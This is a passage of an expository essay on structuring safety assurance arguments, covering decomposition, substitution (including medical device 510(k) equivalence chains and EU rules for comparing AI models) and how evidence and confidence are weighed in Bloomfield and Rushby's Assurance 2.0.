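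Authors can also take their values from a public source. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that the key claims for autonomous vehicles address ethical principles, such as those of the European Union's expert group on AI, and that developers use these principles to define the system's properties. Using a public source makes the choice less arbitrary, but a principle such as fairness is at least as vague as "safe" and needs its own concretion.

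The objection is harder to answer under Assurance 2.0, which accepts only indefeasible justifications. A resident who thinks 36 days is too long has not overlooked any evidence, so more evidence will not remove the doubt. Despite Rushby's objections to Toulmin, a disagreement over what counts as safe enough can be the kind of dispute Toulmin had in mind, in which the parties share no premises.

An author can avoid the problem by naming an authority, as in "the risk meets the criteria that the regulator has published". Evidence can settle that claim, but it is weaker than "the risk is acceptable", and it leaves the regulator and the public to judge whether the criteria are good. Bloomfield and Rushby also want evaluators to finish with a "sentencing statement" that gives their understanding of the system, their assessment of the case and their decision. The evaluators could use it to explain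 why they accept the definition of "safe".

The reply is right that a visible judgement is better than a hidden one. The benefit depends on who reviews the case, because engineers may see nothing wrong with a definition that leaves out a harm to other people.

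## Decomposition: splitting a claim into parts

Even a precise claim is often too broad to support as a whole. No single test could show that a chemical plant contains its chlorine in every kind of shutdown. Decomposition lets the author write one subclaim for planned shutdowns and another for shutdowns after a power cut. Authors normally join the subclaims with "and", so all of them must be true, although Clarissa also supports splits that use "or".

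### What an author can split

The kinds in this table come from Rushby's 2015 summary of Adelard's list, except for hazards, whose absence from that list Rushby found surprising.

| What the author splits | Example | How the split can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Components | A program raises no runtime exceptions because none of its components does | One component sends another a value it cannot handle |
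| Architecture | Partitions stop faults from spreading, and each application works if the others leave it alone | Two applications share a device outside the partitions |
| Property | Data is secure because it is confidential, intact and available | Someone sends messages in another user's name |
| Environment | An aircraft system works on the ground, in the air and in transition | The aircraft lands so lightly that its sensors still report flight |
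| Function | An autopilot holds height, heading and speed | Climbing to hold height costs speed |
| Operating mode | A system is safe in takeoff, climb and cruise | The crew changes mode partway through a manoeuvre |
| Configuration | A vehicle is safe with each approved set of equipment | An owner combines options that nobody analysed |
| Time | A reactor is safe in operation and has a safe disposal plan | The reactor stands idle for ten years before disposal |
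| Hazards | A plant is safe against fire, flood and loss of power | A flood cuts the power |

An author can often split the same claim in several ways, and the choice affects which faults are easy to see. Splitting a claim about a plant by component draws attention to a worn valve, but not to a flood that disables several working components at once.

A step that mixes two kinds of split can be hard to judge. In the control-system example from the Goal Structuring Notation standard, the top goal rests on the subgoals that the developers have dealt with all identified hazards and that they have developed the software to a suitable integrity level. Rushby objects that the first subgoal is about hazards and the second about a method, so a reader cannot tell whether the software causes some of the hazards or protects against them. Rushby's revised version splits by hazard alone. The software's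 integrity level appears further down, as an assumption in the analysis of how likely each hazard is.

### Conditions for a sound split

When a step runs through a list, Bloomfield and Rushby ask for evidence that the list is complete and that the claim "distributes over its elements", meaning that it carries over from the parts to the whole. Their later report adds that a split by hazard must consider combinations, and that subcases should not overlap. The side-claim of a decomposition may therefore have to secure four conditions:

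- Completeness: the list includes every part that matters.
- Carry-over: if the subclaims hold for the parts, the parent claim holds for the whole.
- Interaction: the subclaims cover what happens when the parts affect each other or fail together.
- No overlap: the argument does not count anything twice.

Logically, the only requirement is that the step is deductive, but separating out four conditions gives a reviewer specific faults to look for. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* defines decomposition as "Partition some aspect of the claim". In mathematics, the parts of a partition cover the whole without overlapping, so the definition includes completeness and no overlap but leaves out carry-over and interaction. The paper also notes that its outlines often omit side-claims for conciseness, and that a real application would have to spell them out and justify them.

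### From the parts to the whole

A runtime exception is an error that a program raises while running, such as division by zero. Suppose a team shows that a component for averaging sensor readings raises no exceptions as long as it receives at least one reading. If another component sends it an empty list, it divides by zero. The whole system is free of exceptions only if each component's subclaim holds for every input that the other components might send. The components also have to fit in memory together.

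Some properties of the parts do not carry over to the whole. In Rushby's example, showing that an aircraft's wheels, rudder and wings are safe does not show that the aircraft is safe. A wheel is safe if it bears the load without bursting, but an aircraft with perfect wheels and wings can still run out of fuel or fly into a hill. According to Rushby, whether splitting a claim by component is sound depends on the property, the system and how the parts fit together. A reviewer therefore has to judge each such split separately.

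Subclaims need not be about the same property as the parent claim or set the same limit. Rushby describes a system that has to respond within 10 ms and has three subsystems with limits of 3, 4 and 2 ms. These add up to 9 ms, which leaves at most 1 ms for whatever joins the subsystems. Adding the limits also assumes that the subsystems run one after another and that each limit holds in the assembled system. If engineers measured the first subsystem with the other two switched off, it might take 5 ms when all three share a processor, and the total would then be at least 11 ms.

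In mathematics, the carry-over condition can be a theorem. In an example from Murphy and colleagues, the parent goal is that event *a* precedes event *b* in a model, and the subgoals are that *a* precedes some third event *c* and that *c* precedes *b*. The parent goal follows from the meaning of "precedes", so the author does not have to defend a list of parts.

When a property doesn't automatically carry over from the parts to the whole, the case can include a subclaim about how the parts fit together. *Security-Informed Safety Case Approach to Analysing MILS Systems* (Netkachova, Müller and colleagues, 2015) analyses a gateway that filters messages between aircraft applications with different security levels. The system has to control all communication between these applications, and a perfect filter would not be enough because they might communicate by another route. The case therefore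 also needs a subclaim that all messages between them go through the gateway. This depends on the operating system and its configuration file, and a single error in that file could let applications bypass the gateway.

Netkachova and colleagues also point out that engineers discover some properties only when they work out the implementation. A list of subclaims that was complete for an early design may therefore need additions later.

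### When the parts interact

Two programs deadlock when each is waiting for something the other holds. Suppose program A locks a log file and then requests a database, while program B locks the database and then requests the log file. Each program finishes if it runs alone. If they run together, A may hold the log file while B holds the database, and both will wait forever. The system can therefore deadlock even though each component is free of deadlock, and inspecting A or B separately would not reveal the problem.

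The developers could require every program to lock the log file before the database. The subclaims would then be that each program follows this rule and always releases what it has locked. These are still claims about single components, but together they rule out this kind of deadlock. A partitioned architecture similarly limits how applications can affect each other, so the author can consider each one separately.

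When an interaction is unavoidable, the author can give it its own subclaim. For the gateway, *Investigation into a Layered Approach to Architecting Security-Informed Safety Cases* (Netkachova, Müller and colleagues, 2015) includes a decomposition into safety, security and their interaction. Safety and security can conflict. When the threat of attack is high, the security policy might isolate the most safety-critical applications, but in a difficult flight the pilots might need outside guidance that the policy would block. If both happen at once, the right policy is "very uncertain and undecidable", and the crew may need a manual override. Separate subclaims about safety and security would not reveal this problem.

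A diagram that Rushby reproduces from HARMONICS, a European research project, treats testing tools in the same way. It has subclaims about the test harness, which runs the tests, about the oracle, and about whether the two interact correctly. This is manageable with two tools, which form only one pair. Twenty parts would form 190 pairs, and a subclaim covering them all would need its own argument for completeness. The gateway's case already includes such a claim, "All interactions are captured properly", which is supported by a report about the interactions.

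### When the parts overlap

Overlap between the parts does not always matter. If a car is safe in rain, at night and at all other times, then it is always safe, even though some nights are rainy.

Overlap between the parts matters when the argument adds up evidence from them. Suppose a fleet of cars drives 600 hours in rain and 500 hours at night without an accident. If 200 of those hours were on rainy nights, the fleet drove 900 hours in total, and adding the two figures to get 1,100 would count the rainy nights twice. By contrast, adding the accident probabilities of overlapping hazards is cautious, because it counts some accidents twice and so overstates the risk.

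A general ban on overlap is therefore stricter than logic requires. Bloomfield and Rushby state it while discussing how to combine confidence in the subclaims, where the right formula can differ between splits. They also show that avoiding overlap is not enough. Their example splits the separation of computer tasks into time partitioning, which protects each task's share of processor time, and space partitioning, which protects its memory. These are different properties, but the same operating system kernel may enforce both, so one kernel fault could make both subclaims false.

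### Is the list complete?

Some lists are complete as a matter of logic, such as the division of time into past, present and future. For others, an engineer can check a record, such as a register of approved configurations or a design document that names the components, though the record may leave something out, such as a temporary repair. Hazards are harder to list completely because no record lists them in advance, so analysts have to search for them.

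Whether the split of a property is complete depends on how the case defines that property. Suppose an employee orders a bank transfer and later denies having done so. The data may have remained confidential, intact and available throughout, so splitting "secure" into those three properties can miss the problem. If the case has already defined "secure" as those three properties, the split is complete, and the fault is in the concretion. Netkachova and colleagues did consider such denials for the gateway, because they used STRIDE, a Microsoft list of six types of threat that includes "repudiation".

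An author can complete any list by adding "everything else". For example, the split into ground, air and transition covers every situation if "transition" means whatever is neither ground nor air. But this doesn't remove the difficulty, because the author then has to support a subclaim about all those remaining situations.

Bloomfield and Rushby's example of a test process has three subclaims, but they say a proper theory of testing would probably add several more.

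*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises Assurance 2.0 for lacking a standard way to decompose claims that would ensure a case covers every relevant safety concern. It calls for a universal framework, which might use the stages of a system's life or 5M1E, a manufacturing checklist of man, machine, material, method, measurement and environment. A standard list would make it harder to forget a whole topic, but it would help less with details. For example, people could still overlook a lorry carrying traffic lights even with "environment" on the list.

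### Combinations of hazards

In the control-system example, the developers have eliminated hazard H₁, limited H₂ to a probability of 10⁻⁶ per year, and H₃ to 10⁻³. Rushby labels this step deductive, but points out that it wrongly assumes the hazards are independent and ignores combinations of them. Rushby kept the label because it obliges reviewers to look harder for such flaws.

With H₁ gone, the only combination left is H₂ with H₃. If they are independent, the probability that both occur in the same year is below 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁹. If H₂ always triggers H₃, the probability could be almost 10⁻⁶, a thousand times higher. A reviewer can't tell from the case which figure is closer to the truth, or whether the two hazards together would do much more harm than either alone.

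The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of hazards. A list of *n* hazards has 2ⁿ subsets. One is empty and *n* contain a single hazard, which leaves 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 combinations of two or more. Ten hazards have 1,013 such combinations, of which 45 are pairs, and twenty hazards have more than a million. The author cannot write a subclaim for each, and so needs an argument that covers many combinations at once.

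One such argument is that every combination of two or more hazards contains at least one pair. Suppose ten independent hazards each have a probability of 10⁻³ per year. The probability that both hazards in a given pair occur in the same year is then 10⁻⁶, so the probability that this happens for at least one of the 45 pairs is at most 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. The same limit applies to the probability that any of the 1,013 combinations of two or more hazards occurs.

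This argument is weak because it assumes that the hazards are independent. If a power cut with a probability of 10⁻⁴ per year triggers two of them, the probability of that pair alone is more than twice the limit for all 45 pairs. The team therefore has to look for shared causes before it uses the argument.

Showing that every pair of hazards is harmless would not be enough. A system with three computers may keep working when any two fail but not when all three do. With ten hazards, checking every pair would still leave 968 larger combinations unchecked.

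### What a hazard analysis can show

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest supporting the side-claim about hazards with evidence that the team diligently applied a well-accepted method. One such method is the hazard and operability study, or Hazop, in which analysts apply a set of guide words to each element of a design. Netkachova and colleagues used a version of it on the gateway. For the step in which an application connects to a channel, they used the guide word "more" to identify a faulty application that floods the gateway with messages, and "other than" to identify a malicious application that poses as the gateway and intercepts messages.

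If a design has 12 elements and the analysts use seven guide words, they have 84 combinations to consider. A reviewer can check that the analysts considered every combination and that the team included people who knew the system. But these checks don't show that the list of elements was complete or that the analysts thought of the right problem each time. Analysts also usually consider one deviation at a time, so they can miss problems that arise only when two occur together. Netkachova and colleagues also used STRIDE and an analysis of which parts of the system trust each other, so they might find a hazard with one method that they missed with another.

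Two teams working independently could roughly estimate how many hazards they have missed. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards and the other finds 15, with 12 in common. The second team found 60% of the first team's hazards. If it also found 60% of all hazards, there are 25 in total. The teams have found 23 between them, so two are missing. However, both teams may overlook the same obscure hazards, which would make the estimate too low.

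*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends a method that works down from possible losses to the hazards that contribute to them, and then to the control actions that could prevent those hazards. Each result becomes a claim in the safety case. The paper argues that this builds confidence that the case "has not missed any causal factors". Tracing each result to a claim shows a reviewer that the case includes what the analysts found, but not that the analysts found every causal factor.

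A complete list would not be enough either. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) suggests arguing that an AI system poses no cyber risk by identifying all the critical ways it could cause cyber harm and showing that none poses an unacceptable risk. The side-claim is that the breakdown is comprehensive. Even if it is, acceptable risks are still risks, and together they may add up to an unacceptable one. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar problem with self-driving cars, whose vision systems may misread scenes quite often because there are many possible causes, each of them rare.

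Bloomfield and Rushby concede that "we cannot know that all hazards have been identified". An argument that splits a safety claim by hazard therefore shows only that nobody knows of any circumstances in which the system is unsafe. They would not judge a hazard analysis by the number of hazards it found.

The method's historical record is a better guide to unknown hazards, because it can include accidents that earlier analyses missed. Suppose 50 similar plants, all analysed with the same method, ran for 20 years each and had three accidents from unlisted hazards. Over 1,000 plant-years, that is a rate of 3 × 10⁻³ per plant-year. Reducing a listed hazard from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ would then make almost no difference to the total risk. A new type of plant has no such record from which to estimate this rate.

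Gaps in a list are easier to assess when they are known. For example, a system designed to tolerate two faults could always suffer a third. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to record this as an unresolved defeater on the decomposition, then estimate how likely a third fault is and what it would do. Nobody can make those estimates for a hazard they haven't thought of. Whoever writes the safety case can narrow the parent claim to "the plant is safe against the listed hazards", but the people who approve the plant still have to decide how much to worry about unlisted ones.

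## Substitution: arguing from one object or property to another

Developers often have evidence about one thing but need a claim about another. They may have analysed a model of a plant but need a claim about the plant, or have tested last year's version of a program but need a claim about the new version. Substitution argues from a subclaim S, that an object P has property A, to a parent claim C, that an object Q has property B.

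Suppose a prototype pump passes a 1,000-hour endurance run, and the author wants to claim that the production pump will run for a year without seizing. The production pump is a different object, and running for a year is a different property from passing the endurance run. The author can make both changes in one step, but a reviewer will find it easier to locate a weakness if they are made separately. The author could first argue that the prototype would also run for a year, and then that the production pump would last as long as the prototype. Bloomfield and Rushby treat a change of object alone and a change of property alone as special cases of substitution, and each needs its own kind of side-claim.

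### The same property, a different object

When only the object changes, the side-claim is that P and Q are equivalent in the respects that matter to the property. Two pumps that differ only in the coating on their blades may be equivalent for flow rate but not for water purity, because one coating might flake. The author therefore has to state which respects matter and why. A side-claim that the pumps are "equivalent for this purpose" would only restate the step without justifying it.

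Besides the step from a model to the real system, Rushby mentions arguments that a claim still holds after an upgrade or a change in manufacturing. In software, the two objects are often descriptions of the same program. High-level requirements state what the program should do, and low-level requirements are detailed enough to code from. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of arguing from correctness at the low level to correctness at the high level.

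Engineers can use tracing to argue informally that two descriptions are equivalent. Tracing links each item in one description to the corresponding items in the other. Rushby describes tracing between the requirements for an aircraft system and the high-level requirements for its software. Engineers check that the software requirements correctly specify everything in the system requirements, which reveals omissions. They also check that the system requirements call for everything in the software requirements, which reveals unnecessary functions.

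Tracing can miss problems that arise when the linked items combine. Suppose a high-level requirement is that a valve closes within 2 seconds of a rise in pressure. The low-level requirements are to read the sensor every 0.5 seconds, send the command within 0.2 seconds and drive the valve shut in 1.5 seconds. Every item has a link, but in the worst case the valve closes 2.2 seconds after the pressure rises.

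The formal method is to prove that there is a homomorphism, a mapping from the states of the detailed description to the states of the simpler one that preserves the steps between them. Suppose a simple model of a tank has an inlet valve and an outlet valve, each either open or closed, and an analyst has proved that the two are never open together. The detailed design gives each valve a position from 0 to 100. The mapping sends position 0 to "closed" and every other position to "open". The analyst then has to prove two things:

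- The design's initial state maps to the model's initial state.
- Every step that the design can take maps to a step that the model allows. (Moving a valve from 3 to 4 maps to "open" followed by "open", so the model must allow steps in which nothing changes.)

Every run of the design then maps to a run of the model. If the design could have both valves partly open, the model could have both valves open, which the analyst has already ruled out. The property therefore holds for the design too.

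This proof works in only one direction. A design that never moved either valve would also pass, so the proof doesn't show that the plant can drain the tank, even if the model can. The analyst would also have to show that the design can do what the model does. The kind of equivalence an author needs therefore depends on the property.

A proof also requires a formal description at both ends. Bloomfield and Rushby quote the computer scientist Cliff Jones, who stressed that one can prove only that a program satisfies a formal specification. Nobody can prove that a steel valve behaves like the valve in the design. A worn seal may leak at position 0, and engineers can discover the leak only by inspecting or testing the valve.

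Authors can also split a large substitution into smaller ones. DO-178C requires both high-level and low-level requirements for software at its stricter levels, A to C, but only high-level requirements at Level D. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that people are less confident in one large step from the implementation to the high-level requirements than in two smaller ones.

### The same object, a different property

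When only the property changes, the side-claim is that a theory connects the two properties and that the theory's conditions are met. Most test results need a step like this before they can support a claim about the system. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a strict measure of how thoroughly tests exercise a program. It requires tests to make every decision in the program come out both true and false, and to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

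One conclusion authors draw from this coverage is that the program contains no unreachable code. The inference needs very little theory if the tests have run every statement, because any code that has run is reachable.

Test coverage can support the stronger conclusion that the code contains no unintended functions only if the testers derived their tests from the requirements. If those tests leave some code unexercised, either a test is missing or nobody asked for that code, and engineers must find out which. Testers who wrote their tests by reading the code could report the same coverage without noticing an unintended function. Even tests based on requirements could miss an unwanted entry in a lookup table, because the same line of code reads every entry. The side-claim must therefore cover how the testers chose their tests and whether the program's behaviour depends on stored data.

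Some substitutions rest on a theory that is little more than a track record. Bloomfield and Rushby describe arguing from compliance with a standard to a probability of failure. Aviation rules treat DO-178C Level A as suitable where the probability of failure must be no more than 10⁻⁹ per hour, and Level D as sufficient for 10⁻³. The main support for this step is the good record of earlier software built in the same way, so the author also has to defend an equivalence between the old and new programs.

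### Medical devices and "substantial equivalence"

Most new medical devices in the United States reach the market through a substitution argument. Under the 510(k) route, a manufacturer compares a new device with one or more devices already legally on the market, called "predicates". According to Shapiro's *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must decide whether the new device has the same intended use as the predicate, is at least as safe and effective despite any differences in technology, and raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness. Shapiro considers this the right approach for most devices, and estimates that 98% of devices requiring review before sale take this route.

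As a substitution, the argument has these parts:

- S: The predicate is safe.
- W: The new device is at least as safe as the predicate.
- C: The new device is safe.

The comparison addresses W, but perhaps nobody ever established S. The oldest predicates date from before 1976, when US law did not yet require manufacturers to prove that devices were safe. Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, point out that substantial equivalence supports only the conclusion that a device adds no new hazards and works at least as well as its predicate. They cite an estimate that about 4.3% of devices name a predicate that has been recalled.

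This kind of argument failed for the DePuy ASR XL, an artificial hip joint in which metal moves against metal. Lefkovich and Rothenberg summarise a study by Ardaugh and colleagues, who traced the ancestry of metal-on-metal hips over five decades. The ASR XL combined three characteristics, and its clearance rested on comparing them with different earlier devices, or "predicates", a practice known as using "split predicates". Because the earlier devices were considered safe, the new joint went on sale without clinical testing. It was later recalled because it shed particles.

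Each comparison may have been accurate, but a joint can resemble three devices in three different respects without being equivalent to any of them. No single predicate had all three characteristics, so none could be used to show how those characteristics would work together. A valid argument would have needed another subclaim about the combination, with its own evidence.

Surgical meshes, which surgeons implant to support soft tissue, show how long a chain of equivalences can become. Zargar and Carr (2018), in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, examined the 77 meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015. The 74 with information about their predicates had a median of 33 ancestors, spread over an average of seven generations. Zargar and Carr traced 52 of the 74 back to meshes from before 1976, but could not trace the rest that far because records were missing. Twelve of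 the 74 descended from at least one of three meshes that manufacturers had recalled for flaws in design or materials.

A mesh can descend from a recalled one without inheriting its flaw, and Zargar and Carr acknowledge that it may be difficult to measure how often devices inherit flaws. The ASR XL better illustrates a bad combination than small differences building up over generations. Together, these cases are good evidence that a long chain can end in a device whose safety nobody has established, but weaker evidence that gradual drift has harmed patients. Lefkovich and Rothenberg themselves write that laboratory testing deals effectively with small changes in most cases.

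Equivalence for one use may also be weak evidence of suitability for another. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* reports that surgeons widely use meshes and similar tissue products in breast reconstruction with implants, although the FDA has cleared them only for general soft tissue repair. A new mesh could be equivalent to its predicate for general repair and still be unsuitable for supporting an implant.

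### Why approximate equivalence does not chain

If every device in a chain were at least as safe as its predicate, the last would be at least as safe as the first, however long the chain. But a comparison can show only that any difference is too small for the test to detect, or small enough for the reviewer to accept. These small differences can add up, so even if each device is within 5% of its predicate, the last may not be within 5% of the first.

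Suppose reviewers accept a new hip joint if it sheds no more than 5% more metal than its predicate. If the first joint sheds an amount *x*, the second may shed 1.05*x*, the third 1.05²*x*, and so on. After ten links the limit is

1.05¹⁰*x* ≈ 1.63*x*

The last joint may therefore shed about 63% more metal than the first, even though every comparison was within the limit. After 15 links, the amount may have more than doubled. To keep the total increase within 5% over ten links, reviewers would have to limit the increase at each link to about 0.49%, which may be too small to measure.

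The 63% is a worst case, since some new joints might shed less metal than their predicates. But an author cannot assume the differences will cancel out. If a rougher surface is cheaper to make, for example, each manufacturer has a reason to use the whole allowance.

Each step in DO-178C is meant to preserve correctness exactly, so the extra step does not cause this kind of drift. Dividing a substitution into smaller steps makes it easier to check, but if each step has a tolerance, the author also has to work out what they add up to.

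One solution is to compare every version with the same original, so that each of the ten joints must shed no more than 1.05*x*. US law partly does this. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 360e–4*, which Congress added in 2022, a manufacturer can have a plan of future changes cleared in advance and then make them without a new notification, provided the changed device remains substantially equivalent to the original predicate. Other manufacturers can use only the version from before the changes as a predicate. However, a newly cleared device can still serve as a predicate for the next one, so the chain can continue.

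When devices differ in kind, there may be no single quantity to limit. Lefkovich and Rothenberg mapped the ancestry of the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot, and found 50 devices in 15 product categories, including surgical gauze and operating tables. They think the original da Vinci clearance probably relied on additional testing as well as comparisons. Such testing would be essential, because the differences between an operating table and a robot can't be expressed as a series of percentages.

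### Choosing the respects when the mechanism is unclear

Engineers can tell which differences between two objects would affect a property only if they understand why the first object has it. The flow through a pump, for example, depends on its dimensions, its speed and the liquid, so they can ignore the pump's colour.

A long list of similarities does little to justify a substitution. Two glues might match in colour, thickness, setting time and initial strength, but a trace impurity could make one of them brittle after a year. An author who doesn't know about the impurity might present the four similarities as strong evidence that the glues are equivalent.

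The author could look for past cases where similar-looking products behaved differently, since each may reveal another difference to check for. Changing only one thing at a time also helps, because it leaves the team fewer differences to investigate. But if a mistake would have serious consequences, it is safer to test the property directly, by leaving the new glue under load for a year or running a clinical trial of the new hip. The substitution then only has to justify extending the claim from the tested samples to the rest of the product.

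The problem is especially difficult for AI systems. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that systems based on machine learning may lack the structure and design that could give reasons to believe claims about them. A voluntary EU code of practice nevertheless allows a form of substitution. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer can classify a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to a particular risk, and can then omit evaluation by outside experts. There are three conditions:

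- The developer does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from negligible or immaterial increases.
- The developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk materially.

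These conditions are broad because nobody can give a short list of the features that make a model safe. But the benchmarks are only proxies for harm, and a developer who knows little about the reference model will know of few differences. The code therefore requires the developer to have enough information about the reference model, including its design and safeguards, and to allow a wide safety margin for uncertainty. Even so, a developer can know every detail of a model's design without knowing which details affect its behaviour.

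The code also limits chains. A reference model must either have gone through the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code was published. The first option appears to exclude a model whose developer skipped part of the assessment because the model resembled another. The second has the same weakness as accepting medical devices from before 1976, although the code excludes any reference model if there is reason to consider its risks unacceptable. If a reference model loses its status, the argument for the newer model loses its subclaim, though the newer model may still be safe. The developer then has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped.

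## Evidence incorporation: from an observation to a claim

A substitution starts from an established claim. Below that claim, the case must eventually rest on a record of something people observed, such as a test log or the minutes of a requirements review. Evidence incorporation attaches such a record to a claim, with a side-claim about where the record came from.

A reviewer can judge a decomposition by reasoning about whether the parent claim follows from its parts, but can find out whether a team ran its tests only by observation. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore call evidence steps a posteriori premises, meaning that belief in them depends on observation. A test log can't logically imply a claim, because logic relates claims to other claims and a log is not a claim. To judge evidence steps, Bloomfield and Rushby use epistemology, the study of justified belief, and express the strength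 of a belief as a subjective probability.

The evidence for a single claim is usually a large collection. Bloomfield and Rushby count a whole test campaign as evidence, but not an individual test. Even the apparently simple judgement in DO-178C that "software load control is established" requires someone to check the safeguards for every file that engineers load into the aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby want teams to collect and combine such results outside the argument, in a task they call evidence assembly. The case then needs one claim about the campaign instead of thousands about individual tests.

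### Provenance

For test results, the side-claim can be the parent claim from the earlier example, that the overall test process is trustworthy. For this to hold, the team must have tested the actual software and followed a sound procedure, and the oracle that judged the results and any measuring equipment must have been trustworthy.

A log showing that a program passed all 5,000 tests would look the same if the team had tested last month's release, if the oracle had compared only the first of several outputs, or if a tester had repeated each failed test until it passed and kept only the final result. A reviewer therefore needs records of how the team produced the log.

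Bloomfield and Rushby suggest packaging the results with details of the oracle, the test suite, the test platform, and the versions of the software and requirements. Reviewers can then use a cryptographic checksum, a short code computed from the contents, to check whether anyone has altered the package. Someone still has to review the contents, because a checksum can't show whether they were originally accurate.

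### Measured claims and useful claims

Assurance 2.0 normally takes two steps to get from evidence to a claim about the system. Evidence incorporation supports a measured claim, which states only what the evidence is. A substitution then leads from the measured claim to a useful claim, which states what the evidence means for the system.

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) illustrates this with the inference from MC/DC test coverage to "no unreachable code". Unreachable code is code that no input can cause to run in normal operation, such as debugging code that developers disabled before delivery. It is considered hazardous because a fault might make it run, with unpredictable effects.

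- Evidence: the test results and the coverage report.
- Measured claim: "Requirements-based testing achieved MC/DC coverage."
- Useful claim: "The software contains no unreachable code."

The step to the measured claim involves so little inference that Bloomfield and Rushby normally give that claim a probability of 1, given the evidence. The step to the useful claim has its own side-claim, which might require the team to measure coverage on the executable code, because measuring it on the source code could miss instructions that the compiler added.

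Separating the two steps lets a reviewer tell whether a doubt is about the records or the inference. If an author attached the coverage report directly to the claim "no unreachable code", a reviewer might spend days checking the report without asking why coverage supports that claim.

Skipping the useful claim when judging the evidence can also lead to mistakes. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, someone draws a card from a pack and sees that it is an ace. This raises the probability that it is the ace of hearts from 1/52 to 1/4. Although the ace of hearts is red, seeing an ace is not evidence that the card is red, because half of the aces are red, as are half of all the cards. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend weighing evidence against the useful claim. If a claim has several parts, such as "the card is an ace and a heart", they ask for support for every part.

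### Where to put the armour

Bloomfield and Rushby also use a famous story from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where extra armour would best help its planes survive, and consulted the Statistical Research Group in New York. Damaged planes returning from combat had the following numbers of bullet holes:

| Part of the plane | Bullet holes per square foot |
|---|---|
| Engine | 1.11 |
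| Fuselage | 1.73 |
| Fuel system | 1.55 |
| Rest of the plane | 1.8 |

The figures come only from planes that survived, and of the three named parts, the fuselage has the most holes. The useful claim drawn from them is that armour on the fuselage would save the most planes. An author who had to write the measured claim first might have put "the fuselage is the part of the plane with heaviest damage". Looking for the connection between this claim about damage and the useful claim about survival reveals the mistake, which is that the measured claim should have been limited to planes that survived.

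Bloomfield and Rushby correct the claim to "the fuselage is the part of the plane that can survive heaviest damage". They infer that planes with heavy engine damage did not return. This leads to the advice, credited to the mathematician Abraham Wald, to put the armour where the returning planes have no holes.

By their own definition, however, the corrected claim is not yet a measured claim. The evidence shows only that, among planes that returned, the fuselage had more holes per square foot than the engine or the fuel system. To infer what each part can survive, we have to assume that enemy fire hit all parts about equally. Engines that were rarely hit would have few holes even if they were very sturdy. This assumption belongs in the side-claim of the substitution.

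The story is poorly documented. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found "very little evidence for the best bits" and reports that Wald's surviving memoranda contain no instructions to the military. The central idea is better supported. W. Allen Wallis, who wrote a memoir of the group, recalled that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits, and added that Wald assumed "on good evidence" that hits were evenly distributed.

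The memoranda, reprinted as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980), show what it takes to draw conclusions about the missing planes. In one example, 400 planes set out and 380 return. Of these, 320 have no hits, 32 have one, 20 have two, and eight have between three and five. Wald assumes that enemy fire brought down all the missing planes and that earlier hits do not make a plane more vulnerable to the next one. Under these assumptions, each hit has about a 15% chance of bringing a plane down. The calculation also needs the number of planes that set out, which hole counts from the returning planes do not include.

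### The weight of evidence

The obvious measure of confidence in a claim C, given evidence E, is the probability P(C|E). But this may be high only because C was already probable before anyone saw the evidence. To find out how much the evidence contributed, an assessor has to compare P(C|E) with the earlier probability P(C). A measure that Bloomfield and Rushby attribute to Keynes does this:

log [P(C|E) / P(C)]

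The result is zero if the evidence makes no difference, positive if it supports the claim, and negative if it counts against it.

Experts who dislike giving exact probabilities can use words, which Bloomfield and Rushby convert to representative numbers: 0.5 for "neutral", 0.9 for "confident" and 0.99 for "very confident". If evidence moves an expert from neutral to confident, Keynes's measure is log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.26 using base-10 logarithms, which Bloomfield and Rushby call "rather lukewarm". Even if the evidence made the expert certain, the measure would be only log(1/0.5), or 0.30, because a probability of 0.5 can only double. A fixed threshold for Keynes's measure would therefore be easier to reach for claims that seemed improbable at the start.

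Good's measure, which came out of wartime codebreaking, compares how probable the evidence is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false:

log [P(E|C) / P(E|not C)]

The evidence multiplies the odds of the claim (P(C) divided by 1 − P(C)) by the ratio inside the brackets. Moving from neutral to confident raises the odds from 1 to 9, so Good's measure, which has no upper limit, is log 9, or about 0.95.

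Good also showed that evidence can fit a claim and still count against it. Suppose a bird-watcher knows that the world has either 100 black ravens and no white ones, or 1,000 black ravens and one white one, plus a million other birds in both cases. The watcher picks a bird at random and gets a black raven. This is about ten times as probable in the second world, so it is evidence against the claim that all ravens are black. Good's measure is about −1.

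Both measures are higher for evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false. A program that has passed 10,000 tests would probably pass another hundred similar ones even if it contained a fault, so those tests would add little. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend looking for a different kind of evidence, such as static analysis, which examines code without running it.

### High confidence from weak evidence

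In their December 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby use a small model of software testing to explore how much a successful test campaign adds. They say its inputs were "plucked from the air", so the results do not describe any real system.

The model is a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of which quantities depend on which others, with a probability table for each quantity. The system and the test oracle both depend on the specification, so an error in it can produce both a faulty system and an oracle that does not detect the fault.

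The specification has a 99% probability of being correct. If it is, the system has a 99% probability of being correct, and otherwise 50%. Before any testing, the probability that the system is correct is therefore

0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.9851

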